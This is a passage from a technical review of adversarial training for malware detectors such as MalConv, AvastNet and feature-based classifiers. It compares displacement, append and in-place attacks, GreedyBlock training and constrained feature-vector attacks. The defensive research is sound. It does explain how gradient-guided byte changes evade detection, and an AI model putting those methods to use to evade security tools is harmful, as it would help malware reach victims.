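Training on random changes probably fails because they seldom alter the detector's verdict. The detector already classifies the changed files correctly with high confidence, so the loss on them is small and training has little to correct. The model seems to learn much from an example only if it exploits a weakness the model currently has. A defender can therefore weaken an attack only so far for training, since one guided iteration is enough for a large gain but five unguided ones are not.

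### Training on one attack, facing another

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so a defender also needs robustness to attacks not used in training. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested every detector against all three attacks. The table gives the success rates after a full pass, with the in-place and displacement rows again averaged over the iteration limits.

| Training examples | Displacement attack | In-place attack | Append attack |
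|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| In-place | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| Append, 1% budget | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| All three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Displacement training transferred best to other attacks. It protected against in-place attacks nearly as well as in-place training did, possibly because in-place and displacement attacks both rewrite code. It also gave some protection against append attacks. Displacement and append attacks both place blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, and Lucas, Pai and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on either learns to give such blocks less weight wherever they occur.

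The results by iteration support this account. After training with one iteration of displacement, append attacks still succeeded 79% of the time, hardly less than against the undefended detector, but after ten iterations they succeeded 55% of the time. The first iteration mostly moves code around, and later ones make the filler more misleading, so the training examples become more like the append attack.

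In-place training protected the detector against in-place attacks but did little against others. In-place attacks change existing instructions and can't add blocks of freely chosen bytes, so the detector never learns to discount such blocks. More iterations in training reduced the success rate of displacement attacks only from 88% to 82%, while the success rate of append attacks rose from 80% to 89%, slightly higher than against the undefended detector.

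Testing these detectors only against the attack used in training would greatly overstate their robustness. Lucas, Lin and colleagues recalculated the detectors' robustness, counting each budget as a separate attack. The best in-place-trained detector let through 7% of in-place attacks but 94% of append attacks with a 5% budget, so its robustness was 0.06. The best displacement-trained detector scored 0.29, because append attacks with a 5% budget succeeded against it 71% of the time.

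To see whether the pattern depended on MalConv, Lucas, Pai and colleagues repeated the in-place and displacement training with AvastNet, a raw-byte detector that reads at most 512 kilobytes of a file. They did not have the computing time to repeat the append training. All three attacks succeeded more often against AvastNet than against MalConv, possibly because the altered bytes make up a larger share of AvastNet's smaller input. Training again protected most against the attack it used and somewhat against the others.

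### Training on all three attacks

A defender who expects several attacks can train on all of them. Lucas, Pai and colleagues divided the adversarial examples evenly among in-place attacks and displacement attacks, each of up to five iterations, and append attacks with a 1% budget. An example took 66 seconds to generate on average, about the same as with a five-iteration displacement attack alone, because the very fast append attack offset the slow in-place one.

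The resulting detector had a robustness of 0.67, more than twice that of any detector trained on a single attack. The most successful attack against it was the append attack with a 5% budget, which succeeded 33% of the time. The detector also did better than the undefended model against several kinds of file changes that were not in its training examples.

The researchers noted that the combined detector was somewhat weaker than the best specialised detectors against displacement and in-place attacks, letting through 14% and 13% compared with 9% and 7%. But those specialised detectors had trained on ten-iteration attacks, while the combined detector's training attacks were limited to five. A detector trained only on five-iteration displacement attacks let through 13% of displacement attacks, so the combined detector came within one percentage point of it with a third as many displacement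 examples. The combined detector let through 21% of append attacks, compared with 30% for the detector trained only on those, probably because the displacement examples also helped it detect append attacks.

The main drawback was that the combined detector missed 8.8% of unaltered malware, more than twice as much as the undefended one. Append examples seem to have caused most of this, since training on them alone lowered detection of unaltered malware the most. Lucas, Pai and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of detectors, each trained on a different attack, might work better, but they did not build one. It would have to combine the detectors' outputs without adding up their false alarms, and each detector would still be easy to evade with attacks it was not trained on.

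### Does similarity matter more than strength?

Lucas, Pai and colleagues concluded that making each training example as strong as possible matters less than training on attacks that work like the ones the defender expects. Their best evidence is that training on attacks run for ten iterations protected against attacks run for 200, and that training with 1% budgets gave some protection against attacks with 5% budgets. Greedy-training, which changes influential bytes without keeping the program intact, also gave some robustness to all three attacks.

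The paper's own results complicate the lesson in two ways. Random displacement makes the same kinds of change as guided displacement but gave almost no protection, so similarity in technique is not enough. The effects of strength and similarity are also hard to separate when further iterations change what an example looks like. The ten-iteration displacement examples were both stronger and more like append attacks than the one-iteration examples, so either difference could explain the gain against append attacks.

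An Android experiment suggests that the variety of the examples also matters. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two white-box attacks that could make exactly the same changes, inserting code from benign apps. One, APG, always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it keeps returning to a small set of changes. The other, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and tries many different sequences of changes as it learns.

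The researchers hardened seven detectors with each attack over 15 rounds. After training on REPLICANT's examples, the detectors missed an average of 9.9% of REPLICANT's attacks and 16.3% of APG's. After training on APG's examples, they missed 35.6% of APG's attacks and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. Both attacks could make the same changes, so the difference must come from which combinations of changes the detectors were trained on. McFadden and colleagues credit REPLICANT's wider coverage. But REPLICANT was also the more successful attack in their earlier black-box tests, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of wider coverage from that of a stronger attack. Training on REPLICANT also did more harm to ordinary detection. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8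 after training on REPLICANT and to 77.3 after training on APG.

*Phantomware* reports a similar effect on a much smaller scale. In one malware family, the original MalConv caught only one of ten test files. After further training on five examples from one attack, it caught all ten. When it was trained instead on 49 very similar examples from another attack, it caught only four. This suggests that the size of a training set is not a reliable measure of its value, although ten files are very few, and these were new variants of the malware, not evasive versions of it.

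The same paper objects that the 2023 study used the same attacks for training and testing, so it is unclear whether the detectors would resist unfamiliar ones. This objection is fair for the headline figures of 5% and 6%. It overlooks the study's tests of detectors trained on one attack against another, but those results mostly support the objection, because in-place training failed almost completely against the other two attacks.

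The most direct test of this lesson would be to train a detector on in-place or displacement attacks with the full 200 iterations. Nobody has done this, so nobody has measured what is lost by shortening them. The append attack ran for up to 200 iterations in training, but Lucas, Pai and colleagues had no shortened version to compare it with. They leave full-length training to future work and estimate that it could take several months or years.

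Training on ten-iteration displacement attacks already holds the full displacement attack to about 9% success, so training on the full-length attack could lower that by at most about nine points. The effect of full-length training on attacks that were not in the training data is less certain. The append attack's success against displacement-trained detectors fell from 79% to 55% as the training attacks went from one iteration to ten, and the results do not show where it would level off.

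The estimate of months or years also looks too pessimistic for a limited version of the experiment, because it is based on the speed of the original attack code. In the 2023 timings, each extra iteration of displacement added about eight seconds. If that rate held and every attack on the hardened detector used all 200 iterations, each example would take roughly 27 minutes. With 140 workers running without interruption, a full pass would take about a month, but 10,000 batches would take less than a week. That is enough training for most of the robustness to appear, and a test against append attacks at that point would show whether the extra iterations still helped.

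## Training on changed bytes that break the program

A defender can avoid most of the computation of a real attack by overwriting the bytes that most influence the detector's verdict, though the program will probably no longer start. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a method called Greedy-training, which gave modest robustness but seriously harmed detection on unmodified files. In 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues revised the method as GreedyBlock-training. They reported that it produced a more robust detector than any trained on working adversarial examples, with a fraction of the computation.

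The idea came from the finding that training against either the displacement or the append attack also protected the detector against the other. Lucas, Pai and colleagues reasoned that if the detector was learning to discount misleading bytes, it could also learn to do so from files that do not run.

Approximate adversarial examples include changes that no attacker could use, such as overwriting the malicious code, and omit some that attackers do use, such as making the file longer. Only tests against real attacks can therefore show whether this training works.

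### Finding the bytes that influence the verdict

Greedy-training starts by ranking a file's bytes by their influence on the detector's score. The gradient is the obvious measure because it gives the score's response to a small change in each input, but it fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example in which a function's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though only that input could have produced the output. The same problem can occur when a detector's score for a file is close to the maximum, because the score barely responds to small changes.

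Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the actual input. The influence of the i-th number in the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where F is the model's score, x the input and x′ the baseline. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an influence of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general the influences of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at a series of points on the path. According to Sundararajan and colleagues,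 this takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

For MalConv, Lucas, Pai and colleagues used an empty file as the baseline, which is all padding when input to the network. The path runs through the byte embedding, where each byte is a list of eight numbers, and they added the eight influences to get one figure per byte. The intermediate points on the path do not correspond to any file, but the method only needs the network's gradient at those points.

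### Modest robustness at a high price

Greedy-training then overwrites the most influential bytes, up to a limit such as 1% of the file. It chooses the new values much as the append attack does, but it can overwrite bytes anywhere, including in headers and in the middle of instructions.

After a full pass with a 1% budget, the displacement attack's success rate had fallen from 90% to 67%, the append attack's from 84% to 54% and the in-place attack's from 26% to 22%. Lucas, Pai and colleagues describe these as reductions of 26%, 36% and 16%, which are relative to the original rates. The falls are 23, 30 and 4 percentage points, and with 100 test files the last could easily be chance. After 10,000 batches, the in-place attack had succeeded slightly more often than against the undefended detector, at 30%.

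Clean detection fell from 96% to 76% in the first 10,000 batches and recovered only to 86% by the end of the pass, so the trained detector missed more than three times as much unaltered malware as before. Budgets of 3% and 5% reduced clean detection much further and made the attacks more successful, as large budgets had in append training. Lucas, Pai and colleagues concluded that defenders should not prefer Greedy-training to training on real attacks.

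Even so, training on the broken files made the detector more robust against these two attacks than training on working files made by random displacement, after which the displacement attack succeeded 78% of the time and the append attack 80%. Whether a training example misleads the current detector therefore seems to matter more for robustness than whether it runs. However, random displacement did far less harm to clean detection, leaving it at 95%.

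Lucas, Pai and colleagues attribute the harm to the large difference between broken files and ordinary ones. Lost evidence may be another cause. An append attack leaves the original program in place, including every sign that it is malicious. Greedy-training can overwrite the strongest of those signs while the file keeps its "malicious" label. The detector then has to rely on weaker signs, some of which benign programs may share. If this causes more false alarms, the threshold has to be raised.

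Adversarial training also made Magika, the file-type model, less accurate on ordinary files. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, each training batch paired ordinary files with copies that an algorithm had altered one byte at a time, always making the change that most increased the loss. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the algorithm changed 10 bytes and to below 90% when it changed 15. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 15 bytes is about 1% of its input, the same share that Greedy-training overwrote. In both studies, training with a large share of altered files and a budget near 1% lowered results by roughly ten points, although one measured accuracy and the other clean detection.

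### From Greedy to GreedyBlock

Lucas, Lin and colleagues kept the ranking and the gradient-guided values but made four changes to the training.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues grouped the altered bytes into contiguous blocks. Displacement and append attacks place misleading bytes side by side, so blocks imitate them better than the scattered changes made by greedy-training. The researchers also expected blocks to make the detector rely on larger stretches of a file instead of individual bytes, so that an attacker would have to change more of the file to alter the verdict.

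They added dropout to the input and to the dense layers, which combine the filter responses into a score. Dropout is a standard technique that sets a random share of a network's values to zero during training, which encourages the network to rely on many values rather than a few. Input dropout resembles the random masking that, when used as a defence, badly reduced detection on unmodified files. However, dropout is used only in training, and the finished detector processes the whole file.

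They altered only one file in each batch, whereas Greedy-training altered half. The altered files therefore have less weight in the loss, which should protect detection on unaltered files.

Finally, in further attempts to protect clean detection, they tried smaller budgets, down to 0.25% of the file, and trained for up to three passes instead of one.

To alter a file, GreedyBlock first picks a number of blocks at random, from one to five. It multiplies the file's size by the budget and divides the result among the blocks. For a 200,000-byte file, a 1% budget and four blocks:

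$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.01}{4} = \frac{2{,}000}{4} = 500\ \text{bytes per block}$$

It then computes integrated gradients for the whole file, selects the four 500-byte stretches that contribute most to the detector's verdict, and fills them with random values. For up to ten rounds, it uses the detector's gradient to move these bytes in a direction that increases the loss, then replaces each result with the nearest valid byte. It stops early if the score of a malware file falls below the detector's threshold or the score of a benign file rises above it. Finally, it adds the altered file to the batch with its correct label.

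Blocks might help because MalConv reads a file in windows of 500 bytes, which gives this file 400 windows. If 2,000 altered bytes were spread evenly, each window would contain five. A 500-byte block fills one window or straddles two, and can produce the kind of strong, misleading filter response that an append attack relies on. Lucas, Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the most influential bytes are unlikely to be evenly spread in practice.

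### The best GreedyBlock detector

Lucas, Lin and colleagues used the same data and the same 100 malicious test files as the 2023 study. The table compares their best detector with the most robust detectors from earlier kinds of training. For displacement and append attacks, it gives the success rate at the largest budget (5%).

| Training | In-place attack | Displacement attack | Append attack | Robustness | Clean detection | Training computation |
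|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 26% | 99% | 95% | 0.01 | 96% | – |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 0.29 | 93% | 10,100,000 seconds |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 | 91% | 14,960,000 seconds |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 0.21 | 76% | 200,000 seconds |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 0.83 | 96% | 929,000 seconds |

The most successful attack on the GreedyBlock detector succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 33% for the detector trained on all three attacks. The GreedyBlock detector also missed 4% of unaltered malware, compared with 9% for the other.

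Specialised detectors still did slightly better against the attacks they were trained on. In-place training held the in-place attack to 7%, and displacement training held the 5% displacement attack to 11%. GreedyBlock's result against the in-place attack is surprising, because that attack makes small edits throughout the code instead of overwriting a block of bytes. Imitating the attacks is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the method works.

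The Greedy row understates how well the older method detected unaltered malware. Its figures match the copy of the model saved after 10,000 batches, which detected 76% of it, while the copy saved after a full pass through the training data detected 86%. GreedyBlock's detection rate is still ten percentage points higher than the later copy's.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues also used GreedyBlock to train AvastNet detectors. The most successful attack on the best of these succeeded 12% of the time, a robustness of 0.88, although their text gives 0.71. Clean detection was again 96%. The best AvastNet detector trained on real attacks had a robustness of 0.01, but it was defeated by append attacks, which no one had trained AvastNet on. The experiment shows that GreedyBlock works on a second network, but not that it would beat an AvastNet detector trained on all three attacks.

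### How much computation it saves

The paper's title refers to robust detectors "in hours, not months". The best detector took 929,000 seconds (258 hours, or almost 11 days) to train. Some GreedyBlock runs finished in under 28 hours and others took longer than the best detector's, partly because altering a file takes more rounds once the detector is harder to fool. The best AvastNet detector took 3,213,000 seconds, or 37 days. That was about half the computation of displacement training on the same network, a much smaller reduction than on MalConv.

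The older method's 14,960,000 seconds are a sum over many workers. With 140 workers running constantly, the work would have taken about 30 hours, and in practice a pass in the 2023 study took between one and ten days. A laboratory that already had thirteen servers might therefore have trained the older detector in less time than the new one. GreedyBlock needs only one server, so it saves equipment, electricity and money, but not necessarily time.

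The two figures also measure slightly different things. The older one adds up the time spent producing adversarial examples and leaves out the time spent updating the network. Lucas, Lin and colleagues calculated the newer one from the times at which the software saved each copy of the model, so it covers the whole training process. However, a single training process can use several processor cores at once, in which case 929,000 seconds of elapsed time would involve more than 929,000 seconds of processor time. The true saving could be somewhat larger or smaller than the sixteenfold reduction the figures imply.

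GreedyBlock should be easier to speed up than a real attack. It is almost entirely neural-network arithmetic, which graphics cards do well, whereas much of a real attack is code analysis. In *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary MalConv on about 600,000 files in 19.5 hours with one graphics card. GreedyBlock would take longer than ordinary training on the same equipment, but probably far less time than it took on a server without a graphics card.

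Part of the saving comes from altering fewer files, not from letting the changes break programs. If the batches still held eight files and the best detector took all three passes, GreedyBlock altered about 84,000 files, compared with 220,000 for the older method. Each altered file then accounts for about 11 seconds of training time, whereas a real adversarial example took about 66 seconds to produce. On these assumptions, the saving per example is sixfold, and using fewer examples gives the rest. A defender could also save computation by putting one real adversarial example in each batch.

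### How far to trust the comparison

The abstract says that GreedyBlock detectors are 54% more robust on average than earlier ones. This figure is the difference in percentage points between their score of 0.83 and the mean score of five earlier detectors (0.06, 0.20, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.67). Four of the five were weak against at least one attack because their training had not prepared them for it. GreedyBlock detectors lead the only strong competitor, which scored 0.67, by 16 points.

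That lead is probably a little too large because of how Lucas, Lin and colleagues chose their best detector. They tried 125 combinations of budget and dropout, saved each model after one, two and three passes, attacked all 375 detectors with the same 100 files, and reported the most robust. Any detector's score on 100 files is partly luck, and picking the highest of 375 scores favours the lucky ones. At an attack success rate of 17%, the standard error from the choice of files is about four percentage points. The chosen detector would probably score somewhat below 0.83 on new files.

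Luck probably doesn't explain all of GreedyBlock's lead. All the detectors were tested on the same files, so an unusually easy set would have helped them all. The detector trained on all three attacks was also the best of three saved copies, so selection could have raised its score too. Even if selection added eight points to GreedyBlock's score, subtracting them would leave it ahead at 0.75. Testing the winner on a separate set of files, not used to choose it, would have given a fairer estimate. Selection has much less effect on the clean detection rate, which is measured on 13,906 malicious files.

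The best detector is also not typical of the method. Of the 375 detectors, 129 caught less than 80% of unaltered malware. Some of the settings were extreme, such as dropping 75% of the input, so a sensible defender would avoid many of these failures. But anyone who applies GreedyBlock to new data has to search for good settings, and the 929,000 seconds include only the time spent training the best detector.

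### Altered bytes or dropout?

GreedyBlock combines altered bytes with dropout, and the altered bytes are necessary for its robustness. Some of the 375 detectors had a budget of 0%, meaning they trained on unaltered files, with or without dropout. Lucas, Lin and colleagues found that these detectors had low robustness, and that large amounts of input dropout tended to reduce it further. Defenders therefore can't rely on dropout alone, even though it takes almost no computation.

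It is much less clear how much dropout adds to them, because the paper gives neither the best detector's settings nor its robustness when trained the same way without dropout. A moderate amount of dropout might have contributed several points or nothing.

*EXE-Bench* offers some indirect evidence that random blanking alone does little for robustness. Its 30 detectors include versions of MalConv that classify many randomly damaged copies of a file and take a majority vote. Ponte and colleagues scored robustness from 0 to 1 by how well detection held up as attackers changed more bytes. Ordinary MalConv scored 0.18, a version that blanks random bytes scored 0.05, and one that deletes them scored 0.14. The randomised versions should have had an advantage, because they faced only attacks designed against other detectors. However, voting over damaged copies differs from dropout, and the attacks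 differed from those used to test GreedyBlock.

GreedyBlock also differs from the older training in more than whether the altered files run. The detector trained on all three attacks was trained without dropout, with four altered files in every batch of eight, and for one pass through the data. Its clean detection was still improving when training stopped. GreedyBlock's advantage in clean detection could come largely from using fewer altered files per batch and training for longer, and have little to do with whether those files run. The results support GreedyBlock as a whole, but they do not establish that broken files are better training material than working ones. Testing that would require training a detector on real adversarial examples with GreedyBlock's settings of dropout, one altered file per batch and three passes.

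### Attacks it has not faced

GreedyBlock's tests are in one respect harder than those of the 2023 detectors. GreedyBlock never trains on a real attack, while the 2023 detectors mostly faced longer versions of attacks they had trained on. But Lucas, Lin and colleagues designed the blocks with displacement and append attacks in mind, and six of the seven tests use those two attacks.

They did check whether training a detector to discount large blocks made it easier to fool with tiny changes. They changed between one and five of the most influential bytes in a file. None of 214 attempts fooled the GreedyBlock detector, but only one had fooled the undefended detector, so such small changes posed little threat even without the training.

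Larger changes are a more serious concern. After Magika's adversarial training, attacks almost always succeeded if they changed more bytes than the training examples did. GreedyBlock shows no such jump in attack success within the range tested. No detector had trained on a budget above 3%, and raising the append attack's budget from 3% to 5% increased its success only from 15% to 17%. But the test files were all smaller than 512 kilobytes, so a 5% budget allowed at most about 26 kilobytes of added material.

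Some of the attacks in *EXE-Bench* add megabytes. One copies sections from benign programs into malware, and it needs only the detector's output to choose them. GreedyBlock trains a detector to discount blocks of bytes optimised against it, and it is uncertain whether that would help against bytes taken from real benign software. An attack that uses only the detector's output would also test whether GreedyBlock has merely made the gradient less useful. The in-place, displacement and append attacks all use the gradient, so a detector with a misleading gradient could resist them and still be easy to evade by trial and error. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published tests cannot rule it out.

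No independent replication of GreedyBlock appears to have been published by late 2026, nor any attack aimed specifically at a detector trained with it. *EXE-Bench* would have been a natural place for both, but Ponte and colleagues left out all forms of adversarial training, citing the GreedyBlock paper among others, because it takes too long and because the attack code is unreleased or incomplete. They put the fastest published method at 5.7 days for three passes, which does not match the 929,000 seconds (about 10.8 days) reported for the best GreedyBlock detector. The missing attack code should not prevent anyone from training a GreedyBlock detector, since the training uses no working attack, but it makes the 0.83 hard to check, because that requires running the in-place and displacement attacks against the trained detector.

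## Training on changed feature vectors

GreedyBlock requires a file to alter, even though the altered file will not run. If a detector uses expert-designed features, the defender can instead change the numbers in a malicious program's feature vector until the detector misclassifies it, then train the detector on the changed vector. This training covers only the changes that a particular method finds, and researchers disagree about how well it protects against working malware.

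### Following the gradient

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used on images. Each step changes the vector as follows:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the vector after t steps, α is the step size, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Sgn keeps only the sign of each component, so every feature moves up or down by α. The projection Π then brings the result back within the budget. If the budget is a straight-line distance ε from the original vector, Π shortens the total change from that vector to length ε and keeps its direction. For example, a change of 0.08 in one feature and 0.06 in another has length 0.1. With a budget of 0.05, Π halves these changes to 0.04 and 0.03.

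PGD treats every feature as a number that can take any value. Many malware features are binary, such as whether a program imports a certain function, so a value of 0.03 has no meaning. PGD also ignores dependencies between features, so it can increase the number of imported functions without marking another function as imported.

Early studies of Android detectors dealt with the first problem by rounding each feature back to 0 or 1. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared four defences against twelve attacks on feature vectors, and only adversarial training helped much. They trained a network on rounded gradient-based examples from a small set of apps with 330 permission features. This cut the success rate of the attack used in training from 100% to 7.8%, and that of JSMA, which changes one feature at a time,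 choosing whichever most lowers the malware score, from 100% to 27.5%. An attack that only removed signs of malware still succeeded every time.

That last attack may be hard to use on a real app, because removing a feature can break the program. But Podschwadt and Takabi never built an app from any of the vectors, so the 7.8% does not show how well the detector would work on working malware either. The test set also had only about 50 malicious apps.

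### Searching under rules

A defender can try to exclude impossible vectors by writing rules for how the features must relate. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when a vector obeys the rule and grows as the vector departs from it. For a rule of the form a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b). One rule for Windows programs is that the number of functions marked as imported cannot exceed the program's total imports. A vector with 60 marked functions and a total of 50 would have a penalty of 10.

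The search method, MoEvA2, starts with many copies of the original vector, which satisfies every rule because it came from a real file. In each round it combines pairs of vectors, makes random changes, and keeps the vectors that do best on three aims: a low malware score, a short distance from the original, and a small total penalty. A vector counts as a success if the detector classes it as benign, it lies within the budget, and its total penalty is zero. MoEvA2 needs the detector's scores but not its gradient, so it can attack models made of decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

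The rules strongly affect which vectors the search finds. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on Windows files. An attack that ignored the rules evaded the forest for 52% of the malware, but none of its vectors obeyed them. MoEvA2 found evasive vectors that obeyed the rules for 39% of the malware.

A changed feature vector may not correspond to any real program even if it obeys the rules. Simonetto and colleagues used 24,222 features, marked 88 as unchangeable and wrote seven rules about how others relate. Adding a section to a real file changes its size, section count and byte frequencies together, but a search can change one without the others if no rule links them. Even a complete set of rules would not solve the inverse feature-mapping problem of finding a program that has a given feature vector.

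### The Windows malware experiment

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether such vectors can replace working malware in training. They took 17,584 Windows files, half of them malicious, and trained a random forest of 100 trees on 70% of them. They applied each of four methods to 1,500 malicious files: PGD, MoEvA2, MoEvA2 without its rules, and AIMED, which changes the file itself and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. None of PGD's vectors satisfied the rules, and only 2% of those from MoEvA2 without rules did. All of AIMED's did, as expected, because the researchers had derived the rules partly from files that AIMED produced.

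Dyrmishi and colleagues used adversarial retraining, which is simpler than the alternating procedure described earlier. They generated the examples once, added them to the original data and retrained the forest. They then measured how much of AIMED's working malware each forest still caught, using malicious test files that that forest had classified correctly before the attack (1,069 for the original forest).

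| Examples added in retraining | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on AIMED's malware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The first four rows differ from one another by only a few files, which could easily be due to chance. Training on AIMED's examples cut AIMED's success rate from about 24% to 5%, and accuracy on unaltered files rose slightly.

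Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of changed feature vectors from 1,500 to 6,000, using different original files, but accuracy on AIMED's malware stayed flat. At the speeds they measured, PGD produces 6,000 examples in 12 seconds, so a defender loses almost no time by trying them. MoEvA2 takes 60 hours to produce 6,000 examples in sequence, compared with 19 hours for the 1,500 AIMED examples that worked, so the realistic attack was the better use of computing time in this experiment.

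Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that if unrealistic examples do not help at a small scale, no amount of computation will make them help. A fourfold increase with the same methods and budget is weak evidence for such a general rule. AIMED's examples did help, but the researchers tested the forest trained on them only against AIMED. It might be easy to evade by other means, as the raw-byte detectors trained on in-place attacks were.

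### Botnets and text

The same study found the opposite for botnet traffic. The detectors were neural networks that took statistics about network connections as input, such as the number of bytes sent through each port. The realistic attack, FENCE, follows the gradient but adjusts related features together so that their values stay possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training, using five steps of PGD or FENCE. They then tested the detectors against FENCE with 100 steps.

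They did this for three botnets, called Neris, Rbot and Virut. The undefended detectors caught 0%, 85% and 71% of FENCE's altered traffic. After training with either method, all three caught 100%, although none of PGD's examples obeyed the rules for real traffic. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table of results, but PGD matches FENCE in both.)

PGD training also harmed ordinary detection less than FENCE training did, as measured by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious example a higher score than a random benign one. For Virut, ROC AUC fell from 80% to 79% after PGD training and to 72% after FENCE training. The Rbot result deserves less weight because that detector's ROC AUC was only 64% before any adversarial training, and guessing would give 50%.

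The results for text classification fell in between. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces influential words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug, which takes less computation, misspells them. A spelling and grammar checker caught 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7% of TextFooler's. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on text that TextFooler had altered.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
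|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News | 16% | 17% | 26% |

Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement from training on TextFooler's synonyms. It still gave less improvement when run for 20 passes instead of five. Training on TextFooler also protected against PWWS, another attack that uses synonyms. This is some evidence that realistic examples can prepare a model for more than one attack, although these two attacks are closely related.

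### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain the three outcomes, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the cheap and realistic attacks move the same original input. Let δ꜀ be the change made by the cheap attack and δᵣ the change made by the realistic one. Their directions are compared by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\delta_c \cdot \delta_r}{\lVert\delta_c\rVert\,\lVert\delta_r\rVert}$$

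The value is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The other measure, aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves an input x, divided by the distance from x to the nearest correctly classified example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert}{\lVert x^{nn} - x\rVert}$$

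Here x̂ is the altered input and xⁿⁿ is that nearest example. If a malicious file has an aggressiveness of 0.5, the change to it is half as large as its distance to the closest benign file. For text, the researchers measured both quantities in the last hidden layer of the model.

| Case | Cheap attack | Similarity to realistic attack | Aggressiveness: cheap | Aggressiveness: realistic | Protection from cheap examples |
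|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Botnet, Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Botnet, Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

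Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that approximate examples help when they point in the same direction as realistic ones and are similarly aggressive. The malware rows fit this conclusion, since the approximate examples differ from AIMED's on both measures. The other rows fit less well. DeepWordBug closely matches TextFooler on both measures but gave only partial protection. PGD gave full protection even though it moved Neris and Virut traffic only about a quarter as far as FENCE did.

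The researchers explain the text result by a further property, how widely the examples are spread. DeepWordBug's examples cluster in a few places, while TextFooler's cover more of the region between the classes. For botnets, they point to the features the attacks changed. PGD changed every feature it was allowed to, but both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 the most. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to distinguish between them.

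The malware figures also need some caution. A similarity of 0.39, an angle of about 67 degrees, is well above the near-zero similarity of two random directions among 24,222 features. AIMED's mean aggressiveness of 42.26 may not represent a typical file. The study lists a standard deviation of 629.34 beside MoEvA2's mean of 0.02, which is impossible for a few thousand non-negative values with that mean. The standard deviation presumably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's mean, and most files may have moved much less.

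### Was lack of realism the cause?

The malware and botnet experiments also differed in how they generated adversarial examples. In the botnet experiment, PGD attacked the network being trained, so the examples changed as the network did. The malware experiment used a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a separate neural network trained on the same data and trained the forest on the resulting vectors. A vector that fools the network may not fool the forest, and the raw-byte experiments suggest that adversarial examples improve a detector little unless they exploit its own weaknesses.

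PGD also moved the feature vectors a much shorter distance than AIMED did. Its budget for malware was 0.1, and its examples did not move further when the researchers raised the budget. If a yes-or-no feature takes the values 0 and 1, switching one moves the vector by 1, ten times the budget. PGD could therefore change thousands of such features by tiny fractions but could not mark one new function as imported. AIMED's edits often changed the import features.

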